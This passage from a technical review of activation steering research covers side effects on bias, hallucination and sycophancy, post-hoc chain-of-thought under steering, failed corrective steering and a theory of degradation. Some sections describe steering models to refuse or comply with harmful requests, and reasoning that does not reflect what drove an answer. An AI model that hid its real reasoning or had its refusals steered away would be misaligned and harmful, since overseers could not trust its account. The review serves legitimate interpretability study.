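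Ong and colleagues built a forecast on this idea, using only 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model. They fitted a linear map *W* that predicts the activation four or five layers later from the activation at the steered layer. For each behaviour *j* they also trained a linear probe *r*ⱼ, which estimates the judge's rating from the later activation. The forecast for steering behaviour *i* is

M̂ᵢⱼ = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

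The map carries the steering vector through the layers, and the probe uses the result to estimate the effect on behaviour *j*. The forecast is asymmetric because it uses a vector for the steered behaviour and a probe for the measured one. It can also cover measured behaviours that have no working steering vector.

To test the forecast, the researchers predicted the effects of each behaviour as if they had never measured them, then flagged the 10% of predictions that were largest in magnitude. The predicted direction was correct in 68 to 78% of flagged cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

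The forecast predicts direction better than guessing does, but barely better than plain cosine similarity, which was right in 66 to 75% of the cases it flagged. In a comparison on equal terms, the forecast led by one to four percentage points, and the lead was not statistically significant in any model. The forecast is more clearly ahead in ranking which behaviours a new vector will raise or lower. Its average correlation with the measured ranking was 0.35 to 0.39, against 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosine similarity. Measurement noise would limit even a perfect forecast to about 0.83 to 0.91, so most of the ranking remains unpredicted.

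The forecast is worse at finding the biggest side effects. The tenth it flagged contained only about a fifth of the largest measured effects. A simpler rule, based on how much each behaviour had moved under all the other vectors, did better. Some behaviours, such as giving examples, change under almost any vector. The identity of the measured behaviour alone explained 34 to 49% of the variation in effect size, while the identity of the steered behaviour explained only 5 to 15%. The rule requires some steering experiments first, but they needn't include the new vector.

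The forecast can suggest which behaviours to test before deploying a vector and in which direction they might change, but it can't show that an unflagged behaviour is safe.

### Steering against bias and hallucination

Ong and colleagues mostly measured style and helpfulness. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, used standard safety tests, many of which have correct answers. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to reduce bias or hallucination, among other aims, and looked for changes in other behaviours. They tried five methods, two of which remove a direction from the activations instead of adding one. They rejected any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions, so these results also come from fairly gentle steering.

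The table gives the typical size of the side effects in percentage points, across all methods and models. Each value is a root mean square, so gains and losses don't cancel. For example, changes of +2 and −6 give √((4 + 36)/2) ≈ 4.5. The figure in brackets is the share of the total squared change that came from harmful changes.

| Measured area | Steering against hallucination | Steering against bias |
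|---|---|---|
| Moral judgement | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |
| Social behaviours, including sycophancy | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
| Honesty and common misconceptions | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Bias | 2.9 (83%) | Target |
| Hallucination | Target | 2.2 (52%) |
| Reasoning | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |

Moral judgement suffered most when models were steered to reduce hallucination. The test measures whether the model picks the morally correct answer in short everyday dilemmas. Formatting may explain part of the loss, because the scoring program found no valid answer in 2.0% of Gemma's replies and 3.4% of Llama's across all the steering experiments.

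The evidence on sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is weaker. The table pools it with three other social behaviours, such as favouring the developer's own products. Each of these tests has only about 110 prompts, so a change of four points amounts to four or five answers. GPT-4o judged the answers, and its agreement with human annotators on this benchmark is moderate to good (average kappa 0.71). Siu and colleagues describe these results as trends rather than precise measurements.

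Some side effects went in opposite directions in different models. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers up to 28 points to the left and Llama's up to 25 points to the right. These shifts may not all be changes of opinion. If an unsteered model usually picks the left-leaning statement and steering makes it favour the letter A, its answers will move towards an even split, which looks like a shift to the right. Counting how often the model picks each letter, which revealed the answer bias in the logic experiment, would help distinguish such a bias from a change of opinion.

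Siu and colleagues also improved Llama's moral judgement by up to 21.2 points through steering, but two of the methods made the model more biased and caused it to invent more facts. It is therefore hard to guess which good qualities will improve together.

Reasoning scores changed little, typically by about one point. But the models had to answer multiple-choice questions with a single token, so the tests didn't measure whether steering damages a written chain of reasoning.

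## Reasoning that no longer supports its answer

Researchers can check whether steering damages a model's reasoning only if the model writes that reasoning down, which the model in the quiz experiment did not do. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) steered five small chat models while they wrote out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought. The researchers sorted the resulting mistakes by whether the stated facts were true and whether the answer followed from them.

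The models were Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. They answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions: whether a sentence about history contains an anachronism, whether a statement fits a short logical description, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. "Yes" and "no" were randomly assigned to options A and B, so "yes" was A about half the time.

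### Reading the answer before the reasoning

Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and Cox and colleagues recorded the activation at the final colon, before the model had written any reasoning. Using 500 training questions per task, they computed the difference between the mean activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and those it answered "no". They then predicted the model's answer to a new question from the cosine similarity between that question's activation and this difference.

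They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5. In every model, the AUC was at least 0.988 on anachronisms and social judgements. It ranged from 0.808 to 0.961 on sport and from 0.688 to 0.878 on logic.

Cox and colleagues suggest that the logic answers are harder to predict because the models work them out while writing. Gemma 2 9B fits this explanation, since its accuracy on logic rose from 65.4% to 89.6% when it could reason first. Gemma 2 2B doesn't fit, because reasoning barely changed its accuracy (62.4% without, 62.2% with) and the probe's AUC was still only 0.688. Perhaps its answers were often close to guesses, which no probe could predict.

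A high AUC doesn't mean that the written reasoning has no effect on the answer. If a sentence puts an iPhone in the Second World War, the activation may encode the clash of dates, and any sensible reasoning would then reach the same answer. Cox and colleagues tested the effect of the reasoning more directly by replacing it with "..." for 50 correct answers per model and task. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. But when they replaced it with reasoning that contained a deliberate mistake, between 52% and 78% of the answers on the anachronism task changed. So the models often had an answer before they wrote the reasoning, but the reasoning could still change it.

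### Pushing the answer the other way

The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly and steered it towards the wrong answer. They added the yes-minus-no difference, or its negative, at every generated token, using the layer with the highest AUC. They raised the strength in steps of 2, up to 20 times that difference.

For every model and task, steering flipped more answers than random vectors of the same length. Cox and colleagues plot the flip rates as curves and give no overall figure. The rate for random vectors generally levelled off at about 50%, as one would expect if the model had started guessing. The gap between steering and random vectors was clearest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because random vectors flipped fewer answers in those models.

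These curves are less reliable at their right-hand ends. As steering grew stronger, more replies lacked a readable answer, and the flip rate counts only replies that have one. A point can be based on as few as 20 replies, and most of the curves stop before a strength of 20. The models also sampled tokens at random, so some answers would have changed on a second run even without steering.

A flip rate well above 50% rules out guessing, but the vector could still be pushing the models towards particular words. The options were in random order, so a simple preference for A or B can't explain the flips. However, the models usually repeated the option's wording in their answer ("Yes, the statement is plausible"), and a vector that favours "yes" or "plausible" could influence the answer at that point.

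### Three kinds of faulty reasoning

Cox and colleagues used another model, GPT-5-mini, to judge whether the reasoning behind each flipped answer contained a false statement and whether the answer followed from that reasoning. These two judgements define the classes below. The last column gives each class's share of a random sample of 200 flipped answers.

| Class | Stated facts | Does the answer follow? | Share |
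|---|---|---|---|
| Non-entailment | All true | No | 20% |
| Confabulation | At least one false | Yes | 23.5% |
| Hallucination | At least one false | No | 54% |
| Sound | All true | Yes | 2.5% |

("Hallucination" usually means any invented fact, so the word has a narrower meaning here.)

In one case of non-entailment, where the answer does not follow from the reasoning, Gemma 2 2B was given a problem in which limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand. The model repeated this correctly and added that papayas cost more, but then labeled the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

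The clearest case of confabulation comes from the sports task, where a steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then gave a wrong answer based on that false claim.

In the hallucination example, three birds sit on a branch, with a cardinal to the left of a wren and the wren to the left of a quail. Gemma 2 2B wrote that both clues were about the cardinal and the quail, then denied that the wren was second from the left.

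The boundaries between these categories are less clear than they appear in the table. In one confabulation, Qwen 2.5 1.5B copied the clue that Mel finished above Ada in a golf tournament, then immediately added that this means Ada finished above Mel. In one non-entailment, the same model correctly worked out that a sports car was older than a jeep and a wagon, then concluded that the sports car was the newest. The model reversed an ordering both times, but the labels differ because the first reversal came in the middle of the reasoning and the second came at the end.

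Hallucination also includes text that was becoming incoherent. When asked whether it is appropriate to wish you were disabled, Qwen 2.5 3B produced rambling text about a "choyevness" in the phrase before answering yes. This output is closer to decoding corruption than to a reasoning error.

Hallucination's share tended to grow as steering got stronger and was consistently higher on the logic task, though Cox and colleagues show these trends only as curves. The 54% in the sample therefore depends on how many strong settings it included, and a user who steered gently would probably see a different mix.

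### How far to trust the labels

The judge labelled the 200 answers twice and gave the same label 81.5% of the time, a Cohen's kappa of about 0.68. When the label changed, it usually changed to hallucination. This happened to 13 of the 47 answers first labelled confabulation and 11 of the 40 first labelled non-entailment.

The judge's agreement with itself is also weak evidence that it was right. Its prompt included the correct answer and stated that the model's answer was wrong, which encourages the judge to find a fault somewhere. On social questions, the fault may be a matter of opinion. For example, when a model described "telling on people" as whistleblowing, the judge counted this as a false statement.

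A more important gap is that the researchers didn't classify the models' mistakes without steering. Unsteered models got 10% to 38% of the questions wrong even when they reasoned first, depending on the model and task. If those mistakes split into the same three classes in similar proportions, steering would produce more errors but not a new kind.

### Changed reasoning or a forced conclusion?

Cox and colleagues argue that steering changes an internal representation of the answer. They point out that confabulation is evidence against a general collapse in the model's abilities, because inventing a fact that supports the wrong answer takes some skill. They take non-entailment, where the reasoning doesn't support the final answer, as evidence that steering can change the answer without acting through the reasoning.

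Both arguments are reasonable for the cases they cover, but together those cases make up less than half of the sample. In the largest class, the facts are false and the conclusion doesn't follow, which is roughly what a general collapse would look like. The random vectors show that collapse can't explain all the flips, but it may still explain many of them, particularly at high strengths.

Cox and colleagues acknowledge that the vector also acted on the tokens of the final answer. Non-entailment could therefore be answer bias, where the model reasons soundly but steering forces a "no". In the contradiction-label experiment, steering the label alone was enough to flip it. Stopping the steering just before the answer would help separate the two explanations. If the wrong answers remained, the reasoning must have led to them; otherwise, steering had forced the conclusion. The researchers leave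 this test for future work.

Projecting the vectors onto the vocabulary gave some evidence that they encode more than "yes" and "no", since it brought up relevant words such as "impossible" for anachronisms. For Gemma 2 2B, though, the top words on the logic task included "Hotspur" and "awtextra", so the evidence is patchy.

The results may not apply to models trained to reason at length. In GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, early activations predicted the answer much less well on every task except anachronisms. Even on anachronisms, steering flipped barely more answers than random vectors did. Such a model may rely more on the text it has written. But this is only one model, and another steering method might have worked.

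Steering can also make the written reasoning better reflect what influenced the answer. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gave models a cue that pointed to a wrong answer and checked whether they mentioned it in their reasoning. Steering reliably increased mentions of the cue only in the largest model tested, Gemma 3 12B. Where it worked, it also worked for other cues and datasets. The paper raises the concern that steering may draw attention to the cue and so make the model rely on it more.

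### Mistakes that steering couldn't repair

Turning a right answer into a wrong one is presumably easier than the reverse. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) tried to steer Llama 3.1 8B from wrong answers to right ones on multiple-choice questions from medical exams.

The target was a failure that Liu calls overthinking. The model answered each of 10,178 training questions ten times. If at least six answers were right, any wrong ones longer than 200 tokens counted as overthinking. Over 99% of all wrong answers were that long, so in practice the label means a wrong answer to a question that the model usually gets right. It doesn't show that the length caused the mistake. About 31% of the wrong answers were labeled as overthinking.

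A linear classifier could pick out overthinking from the model's activations, but not very well. It was right 71.6% of the time, against 66.7% for always answering "not overthinking", and it caught only 34% of the actual cases. (The abstract calls the 71.6% balanced accuracy, which weights both groups equally. According to the body of the paper, the balanced figure is 62.3%.)

The classifier also used the last token of the finished reply. At the end of the prompt, before the model had done any reasoning, its balanced accuracy was 54.4%, barely better than chance. Most of the signal therefore appears only as the model writes, which is late to prevent a mistake.

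Liu tried 29 ways of adding fixed vectors, varying how to compute them and where and how strongly to add them. At a typical strength, the added vector was about 17% as long as the activation. With vectors matched to the type of failure, accuracy on 1,273 test questions changed by −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4). Nine settings on Qwen2.5 7B also made no clear difference.

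However, when Liu repeated some of the runs and kept the full text, steering had changed 38% to 56% of the answers. The answers also clustered on one option, which received 33% to 52% of them, compared with 20% if they were spread evenly over the five options, so at least part of the effect was answer bias. In these runs, the overthinking vector made at least twice as many answers wrong as it corrected, which is hard to reconcile with an average effect near zero. Liu doesn't explain the difference.

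One vector did clear harm. Adding it lowered accuracy by 12.1 points, even though it represented what correct answers had in common compared with all kinds of mistakes. Liu attributes the harm to overlap between these directions and ones the model needs for the task. By Liu's measure, 88% of the overthinking vector lay along this shared direction. Removing the overthinking direction from the activations lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. Liu notes that the model might equally well need the overthinking direction itself to reason correctly.

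Another, simpler reason may be that a vector that makes a model refuse pushes it towards the same behaviour on every prompt. The correct option changes from one medical question to the next, so there is no single answer for a constant push to favour.

### The control with refusal

A null result could also come from a bug that stopped the vectors from reaching the model. To check for this, Liu used the same code to steer Llama's refusals. Liu computed a vector from 20 harmless and 20 harmful prompts and tested it on 50 borderline ones.

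Without steering, the model refused 4 of the 50 prompts. Steering towards refusal raised this to 9 at the best setting, and steering towards compliance left it at 3 to 5. Across the settings, the model refused seven prompts more often when steered towards refusal than when steered towards compliance, and refused none less often. If the direction of steering made no difference, the probability that all seven would differ in this way would be (1/2)⁷, or about 0.008.

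The refusal control shows that the code worked, but not that the medical vectors had an equally good chance of working. The control used layers 26 to 28 and strengths of 2 to 6, while most of the medical steering used layers around 15 to 17 and strengths of 0.5 to 3. Refusal also takes only a few opening words, whereas a medical answer depends on a long chain of steps.

Liu got somewhat better results by training a small neural network on the same examples to compute a different change for each activation. Accuracy rose from 66.8% to 69.7%, as the edit corrected 140 answers and made 104 correct ones wrong. It changed only a quarter of the answers and did not favour any letter. This suggests that adding the same vector every time causes part of the problem, though the gain is small (p = 0.025) and comes from a single trained network. Asking the model ten times and taking the most common answer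 gained 7.4 points but took ten times as much computation.

### An arithmetic game with exact labels

In October 2026, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues reported a similar gap in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*. They trained a tiny model, with three million parameters, on a number puzzle in which a program can check every step, so nobody has to judge the reasoning. In one example, the model has to make 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75. If it starts with 10 × 50 = 500, it can subtract 75 and finish. If it starts with 6 × 75 = 450, it can no longer reach the target without going back.

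By the end of a solution, linear probes predicted with an AUC of about 0.94 whether the final answer would be right. But steering with the probes' directions didn't reliably produce more right answers, and neither did steering with difference-of-means vectors or with vectors optimised to make correct answers more likely. In the main experiments on attention heads, steering at best corrected five answers on 256 test puzzles and made three or four right answers wrong. Adding vectors at more points in the solution changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

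Most of these interventions changed so few answers that they are weak evidence about stronger ones. A model this small, trained on a single game, may also differ from a general language model. But the experiment removes the suspicion that the medical result came from noisy labels.

### Three reasons for a lower score

When steering lowers a score on a reasoning test, the model may have lost some of its ability to solve the problems. It may also have reasoned correctly but given an answer that the steering forced, or given the right answer in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. The score alone doesn't show which of these happened, and each needs a different fix.

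*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark for steering methods, reports the largest recent drop. One of its tasks is to shorten a model's solutions to mathematics problems without making them less accurate. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Change in length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50.6% |
| Prompt | −29.6% | 47.2% |
| Difference of means | −19.3% | 30.6% |
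| Main axis of paired differences | −20.0% | 30.6% |
| Classifier weights | −22.8% | 33.8% |
| Main axis of all activations | −3.0% | 49.0% |

Shorter solutions can't explain most of the drop in score, because the prompt shortened them further and lowered the score by only 3.4 points. The steered model probably skipped necessary steps. However, the scoring counts a missing final answer as wrong, so it can't distinguish bad reasoning from a solution that never stated an answer. In Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the same methods barely shortened the solutions and lowered the scores only slightly.

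*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (November 2026) gives better evidence of harm to the reasoning itself. Steering models to be more confident made their answers 8.4% to 20.0% shorter. Olmo 3 32B's accuracy on the AIME, a hard mathematics competition, fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. When steering began only after the first 5,000 tokens, most of the accuracy loss disappeared, as did part of the reduction in length. A loss caused by a forced conclusion or a scoring problem should have remained, since the later steering still covered the final answer. The most likely explanation is that early steering kept the model from going back over steps it needed to reconsider.

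Some steered models score too low for lost ability to be the only cause. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) steered Gemma 3 12B with features that had seemed related to reasoning. One of them cut accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%. GPQA questions usually have four options, so a model that had lost all its knowledge of science but still picked a letter would score about 25%. The lower score suggests that many of the answers were missing or unreadable.

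Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, measured the scoring problem by marking the same outputs with two methods. The strict method took the last number in the output as the answer, while the lenient one accepted the correct number anywhere in the output. One problem was to find how many lots of five apples Peter could buy for 60 dollars at 5 dollars a lot. The model correctly worked out 12 but then wrote "5 apples", so the strict method took 5 as the answer.

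On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, strict and lenient scoring gave almost the same accuracy for unsteered Gemma 2 9B (22.3% and 22.4%). With steering, accuracy was 53.4% under strict scoring and 58.7% under lenient scoring, so strict scoring penalised the steered model more. However, lenient scoring can mark a wrong solution as correct if the right number happens to appear in its working.

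### When accuracy holds

Steering for a purpose unrelated to reasoning often leaves benchmark scores unchanged. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) rotated activations instead of adding a vector. They chose a plane containing the refusal direction and turned each activation's component in that plane to a set angle, without changing the component's length or anything outside the plane. The models refused harmful requests at some angles and complied at others.

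They tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on six short benchmarks, including school mathematics and general knowledge, at 10° intervals around the circle. Accuracy mostly held and sometimes rose above the unsteered level. The exception was Qwen2.5 3B, which got worse on all the benchmarks between 160° and 280°. Its mathematics score fell partly because it often gave the right answer in a format that the strict scorer rejected.

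This is good evidence that steering needn't harm reasoning, but each benchmark had only 100 questions, so a loss of several points could go unnoticed. The tested version also rotates an activation only if it already points towards refusal. Activations for harmless prompts, such as the benchmark questions, tend to point the other way, so the method may have left much of the reasoning untouched. That is an advantage for a user who wants to change only refusals, but it means the stable scores can't show how well a model reasons when its activations are edited at every token.

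### Gains from the first word

Steering raised Gemma 2 9B's GSM8K score from 22.4% to 58.7% by the lenient method in Xie's experiment, but this may not reflect better reasoning. The steering vector was the mean difference between activations with and without worked examples in the prompt, and it consistently made the model begin its answer with the word "First". So Xie tried adding "First" to the end of the prompt without the vector.

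| Gemma 2 9B | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 22.4% | 64.7% |
| Steering vector | 58.7% | 56.0% |
| "First" added to the prompt | 58.2% | 57.4% |
| Eight worked examples | 69.7% | 80.6% |

The word "First" alone accounts for nearly the whole gain. It also reproduces the loss on SVAMP, a set of shorter word problems. This version of Gemma had no chat training, and without a cue it probably tended to answer straight away. An answer that opens with "First" almost has to continue with steps, which help on problems that need several.

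Xie also steered with a single feature from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features. The strength started at 400 and fell to about 1 within eight or nine tokens, so the steering mainly affected the opening. This gave 52.2% on GSM8K, and adding the word "to" gave 51.6%.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* found the same thing with vectors trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. In Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a vector at the last layer mostly made the model more likely to start its response with "To". Adding "To" to the prompt improved average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. For Llama 3.1 8B the word was "Step", and adding it to the prompt worked better than the vector with greedy decoding.

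Some gains involve more than the opening word. In the Qwen model, a vector at the second-to-last layer did better than the one at the last layer. Both favoured "To", but the earlier-layer vector also promoted words about the process, such as "calculations" in place of "solution", and symbols that introduce code or a new line. Most of its effect depended on how the last layer processed it.

When the gain comes from the first word, the model still solves more problems, and the solutions are its own. But it already had the ability to solve them, and a user could get most of the benefit by typing one word.

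### Newer reports of better reasoning

Cai and colleagues also tested steering meant to improve accuracy. They computed vectors from correct solutions by GPT-5.1 and each model's own solutions to problems in MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, then tested the vectors on 280 other MATH500 problems. The best method for each model raised accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points, or two to nine problems.

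The gains didn't carry over consistently to competition problems. With one method, Qwen3 8B solved 8 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems instead of 3, but no method improved its score on the AMC, an easier competition. With the same method, Llama 3.1 8B solved 14 of the 40 AMC problems instead of 10, but one AIME problem instead of two. Much of this variation may be noise because the tests have so few problems.

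Other 2026 papers report higher scores without showing what improved. *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that vectors for several types of logical reasoning all raised accuracy on GSM8K. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) reported higher scores for Qwen2.5 14B on four reasoning tests. The scoring program in that paper looks for the answer after a set phrase such as "So the answer is", so a vector that makes the model use the phrase more often could raise the score without improving the reasoning. This is less likely because the prompts included worked examples in the right format.

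*Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) tested models on syllogisms, where they tend to mistake a believable conclusion for a valid argument. Removing the direction for believability raised a Qwen3 model's score to 100%. A push towards one label can't produce a perfect score on this test, because answering "no" every time scored no better than chance. The method worked only when the vector came from the same kind of syllogism as the test, and only in a model that could already do the task, so it couldn't help Llama 2, which answered "no" to everything.

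*Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (Le, Hua and Chawla, November 2026) makes the strongest case that steering can improve reasoning. They trained four small models on mathematics problems, sometimes giving the first half of the solution as a hint. Alongside each model, they trained a steering vector to imitate the hint's effect, so that it could replace the hint during testing. The table shows each trained model's average results on four sets of competition problems, with the vector on and off.

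| Model | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 35.7% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 51.3% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 18.9% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.5% | 35.2% |

The vectors also helped with programming tasks and logic questions, although the researchers had trained them only on mathematics.

The percentages are pass@8 scores, which count a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts is right. A vector could raise this score by making the attempts more varied, even if the average attempt got no better. Variety alone is unlikely to help much on competition problems, where the answer can be almost any number, but it can help a great deal on multiple-choice questions, since eight random guesses among four options include the right one 90% of the time. The gains on the logic questions, 3.7 to 9.1 points, are therefore weaker evidence than the gains in mathematics.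 Le and colleagues compare the vector with other training methods. Comparing it with a fixed opening word, like "First" or "To", would show how much of the gain comes from the way the solutions begin.

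## Corrupted tokens and the limit of strong steering

Some steered outputs are too damaged to contain any reasoning. The model prints stray symbols, repeats a phrase until it reaches its length limit, or writes the same thing regardless of the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues have the most complete theory of how increasing the steering strength leads to such output. They solved a simplified model exactly and looked for the same patterns in eleven real models. Their results explain a good deal about how a model chooses the next token, but much less about what happens over a whole text.

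### A model simple enough to solve

The simplified model has a vocabulary divided into concepts that don't overlap. One example has nine tokens: the lowercase letters a, b and c, the capitals A, B and C, and three Greek letters. Each context contains tokens from only one concept, such as "aab" or "ABB". A token is more likely after a context from its own concept than after one from another concept, so "b" is more likely after "aab" than after "ABB".

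This model stores one activation *h* for each context and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits, without attention or layers. Training can set each activation freely, so the model can learn its data exactly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume that it has, which means the probability it predicts for each next token equals that token's frequency after the same context in the training data.

The steering vector is a difference of means, from contexts with the target concept and an equal number without it. Because the logits depend linearly on *h*, adding αv to the activation adds α times the average difference in logits between the two groups. In a perfectly trained model the logits are also logarithms of the true probabilities, apart from a constant that the softmax cancels. Steering therefore adds αM(z) to the logit of each token *z*, where

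M(z) = (average of log p(z | context) with the concept) − (the same average without it)

This quantity is the token's log-odds. A token with M = 1 is typically *e* ≈ 2.7 times as likely after contexts with the concept as after contexts without it, and a token with M = 0 is equally likely after either. Tokens that belong to the target concept have a positive M, and all others have an M of zero or below.

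Exponentiating the logits gives the probabilities under steering:

p_α(z) = p(z) · exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) · exp(αM(z′))

So steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM(z)), then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. The constant bonus that pushed a model towards "contradiction" works the same way, but for one label. Here every token in the vocabulary has its own bonus, whose size does not depend on the prompt.

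### Why a token rises and then falls

Suppose the target concept is joy and the next word can be one of three. "Ecstatic" has a probability of 0.05 and M = 2, "pleasant" has 0.15 and M = 1, and "ordinary" has 0.80 and M = 0. At α = 1, steering multiplies the three probabilities by e² ≈ 7.39, e ≈ 2.72 and 1, which gives 0.369, 0.408 and 0.800. Dividing by their sum, 1.577, gives the second row of the table.

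| α | Ecstatic | Pleasant | Ordinary | Average M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 15.0% | 80.0% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 23.4% | 25.9% | 50.7% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 58.9% | 23.9% | 17.2% | 1.42 |
| 4 | 94.3% | 5.2% | 0.5% | 1.94 |

"Pleasant" is a joyful word and steering always multiplies it by more than 1, yet it ends up rarer than it started. The last column explains why. The rate at which a token's probability changes is

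dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) · (M(z) − average M)

where the average weights each token by its current probability. "Pleasant" gains as long as the average is below its own M of 1. But steering keeps raising the average by favouring tokens with a high M, and at α ≈ 1.39 it reaches 1. "Pleasant" peaks there at 27.3% and then loses ground to "ecstatic".

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this rise and fall, which they call a bump, happens to every token except those with the highest M, which only rise, and those with the lowest, which only fall. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it, so over some range of strengths the unwanted tokens are already falling while several wanted ones are still available.

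The strength at which "pleasant" peaks depends on the context. If the three words had started at 0.5%, 1.5% and 98%, "pleasant" would peak at α ≈ 2.64. At α = 2, the probability of "ecstatic" would then be 20%, compared with 59% in the original context. A fixed strength can therefore be too weak at one word of a sentence and too strong a few words later.

The example also shows how measuring the target concept can hide the damage. The combined probability of the two joyful words rises from 20% to 49%, 83% and finally 99.5%. In the simplified model, the total probability of the target concept's words always rises with α, but by α = 4 almost no choice of words is left.

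### Why the damage starts slowly

Cross-entropy measures how well the model predicts ordinary text. For a single context, the increase caused by steering is

ΔCE(α) = log Σ p(z) · exp(αM(z)) − α · Σ p(z)M(z)

The slope of this function is the average M under steering minus the average M without it. At α = 0 the two are equal, so the slope is zero and there is no term proportional to α. The slope then grows at a rate equal to the variance of M, which gives

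ΔCE(α) ≈ ½ · Var(M) · α²

for small α. The full theorem averages this variance over all contexts, according to how often each occurs.

In the example, the average of M is 0.25 and the average of M² is 4 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.15 = 0.35. The variance is 0.35 − 0.25² = 0.2875, so the coefficient of α² is about 0.144.

| α | Exact rise in cross-entropy | 0.144 × α² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0015 | 0.0014 |
| 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.036 |
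| 1 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 4.06 | 2.30 |

The approximation is good for small α but far too low by α = 2. It still explains why weak steering can seem to have no side effects. Near zero, the intended effect grows in proportion to α while the side effects grow with its square, so halving a small α halves the intended effect but cuts the side effects to about a quarter.

The effect also depends on how evenly the model spread probability across the possible words before steering. If "ordinary" had started at 99% and the other two words at 0.5% each, the coefficient would be 0.012, about a twelfth as large. Gentle steering therefore has little effect where the next word is nearly certain, as in the second half of a common phrase, and a larger effect where many words could follow.

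### What "necessarily degrades" covers

Taimeskhanov and colleagues summarize the theorem as "steering necessarily degrades global performance", where global performance means average prediction on the data the model learned. If the predictions already match the true frequencies, any change to them, from steering or anything else, makes the average prediction worse. "Necessarily" therefore depends on the assumption of perfect training. Only the rate, including its link to the variance of M, is specific to steering.

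A little steering can help a model that is imperfectly trained. Suppose the true frequencies of the three words are 10%, 20% and 70%, while the model still predicts 5%, 15% and 80%. Steering at α = 0.4 changes its predictions to 9.8%, 19.7% and 70.5%, which lowers cross-entropy by 0.033. Steering helps here because the model was underestimating joyful words and the vector happened to correct this.

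The theorem also does not rule out gains on a particular task. A model can predict web pages slightly worse and still answer more questions correctly, as Gemma 2 9B did when steering made it begin its solutions with "First". In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, a one-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics and common-sense questions first rose with steering strength, then began to fall at 0.5, the highest strength tested. Across a broad range of strengths, the model was more accurate with steering than without it.

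Cross-entropy also depends on which text is scored. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measures it on the steered model's own answers, scored by the same model without steering but with a system prompt that asks for the desired trait. For two of the methods tested, cross-entropy was lowest near the strength that worked best. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because low cross-entropy here only means that the steered answer looks natural for a model told to behave that way. Cross-entropy also shouldn't be the only check. When another of the methods steered towards compassion at strengths of 4 and above, answers grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000.

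### When the prompt stops mattering

In the simplified model, the probability of the token with the highest M approaches 100% as α grows, and cross-entropy rises without limit. Real models behave differently at very high strengths because they normalise their activations.

Steering at one layer changes the final activation to

h + αv + R(α)

where *h* is the original activation at the steered layer and R(α) is everything that the later layers add. Each later layer normalises its input before using it. However large α becomes, the layer receives an input of standard size, so its output stays within a fixed bound and so does R(α). Only the middle term keeps growing.

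The model then normalises the sum, which removes its length and keeps its direction. Once αv is much longer than the other two terms, the sum points almost exactly along *v*. The logits approach those the model would produce from the normalised steering vector alone, and the prompt no longer affects them.

The toy model with the tokens "yes", "no" and "§" can illustrate this if we add a step that rescales every activation to length √2 before the logits. The steering vector is again (2, 1). The table shows the three tokens' probabilities for two prompts with different activations.

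| α | Prompt with activation (1, 2) | Prompt with activation (−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.8%, 63.5%, 2.7% | 13.0%, 86.8%, 0.2% |
| 6 | 35.3%, 22.2%, 42.5% | 38.5%, 27.2%, 34.3% |
| 100 | 29.7%, 16.0%, 54.3% | 29.9%, 16.1%, 54.0% |
| Limit | 29.3%, 15.6%, 55.1% | 29.3%, 15.6%, 55.1% |

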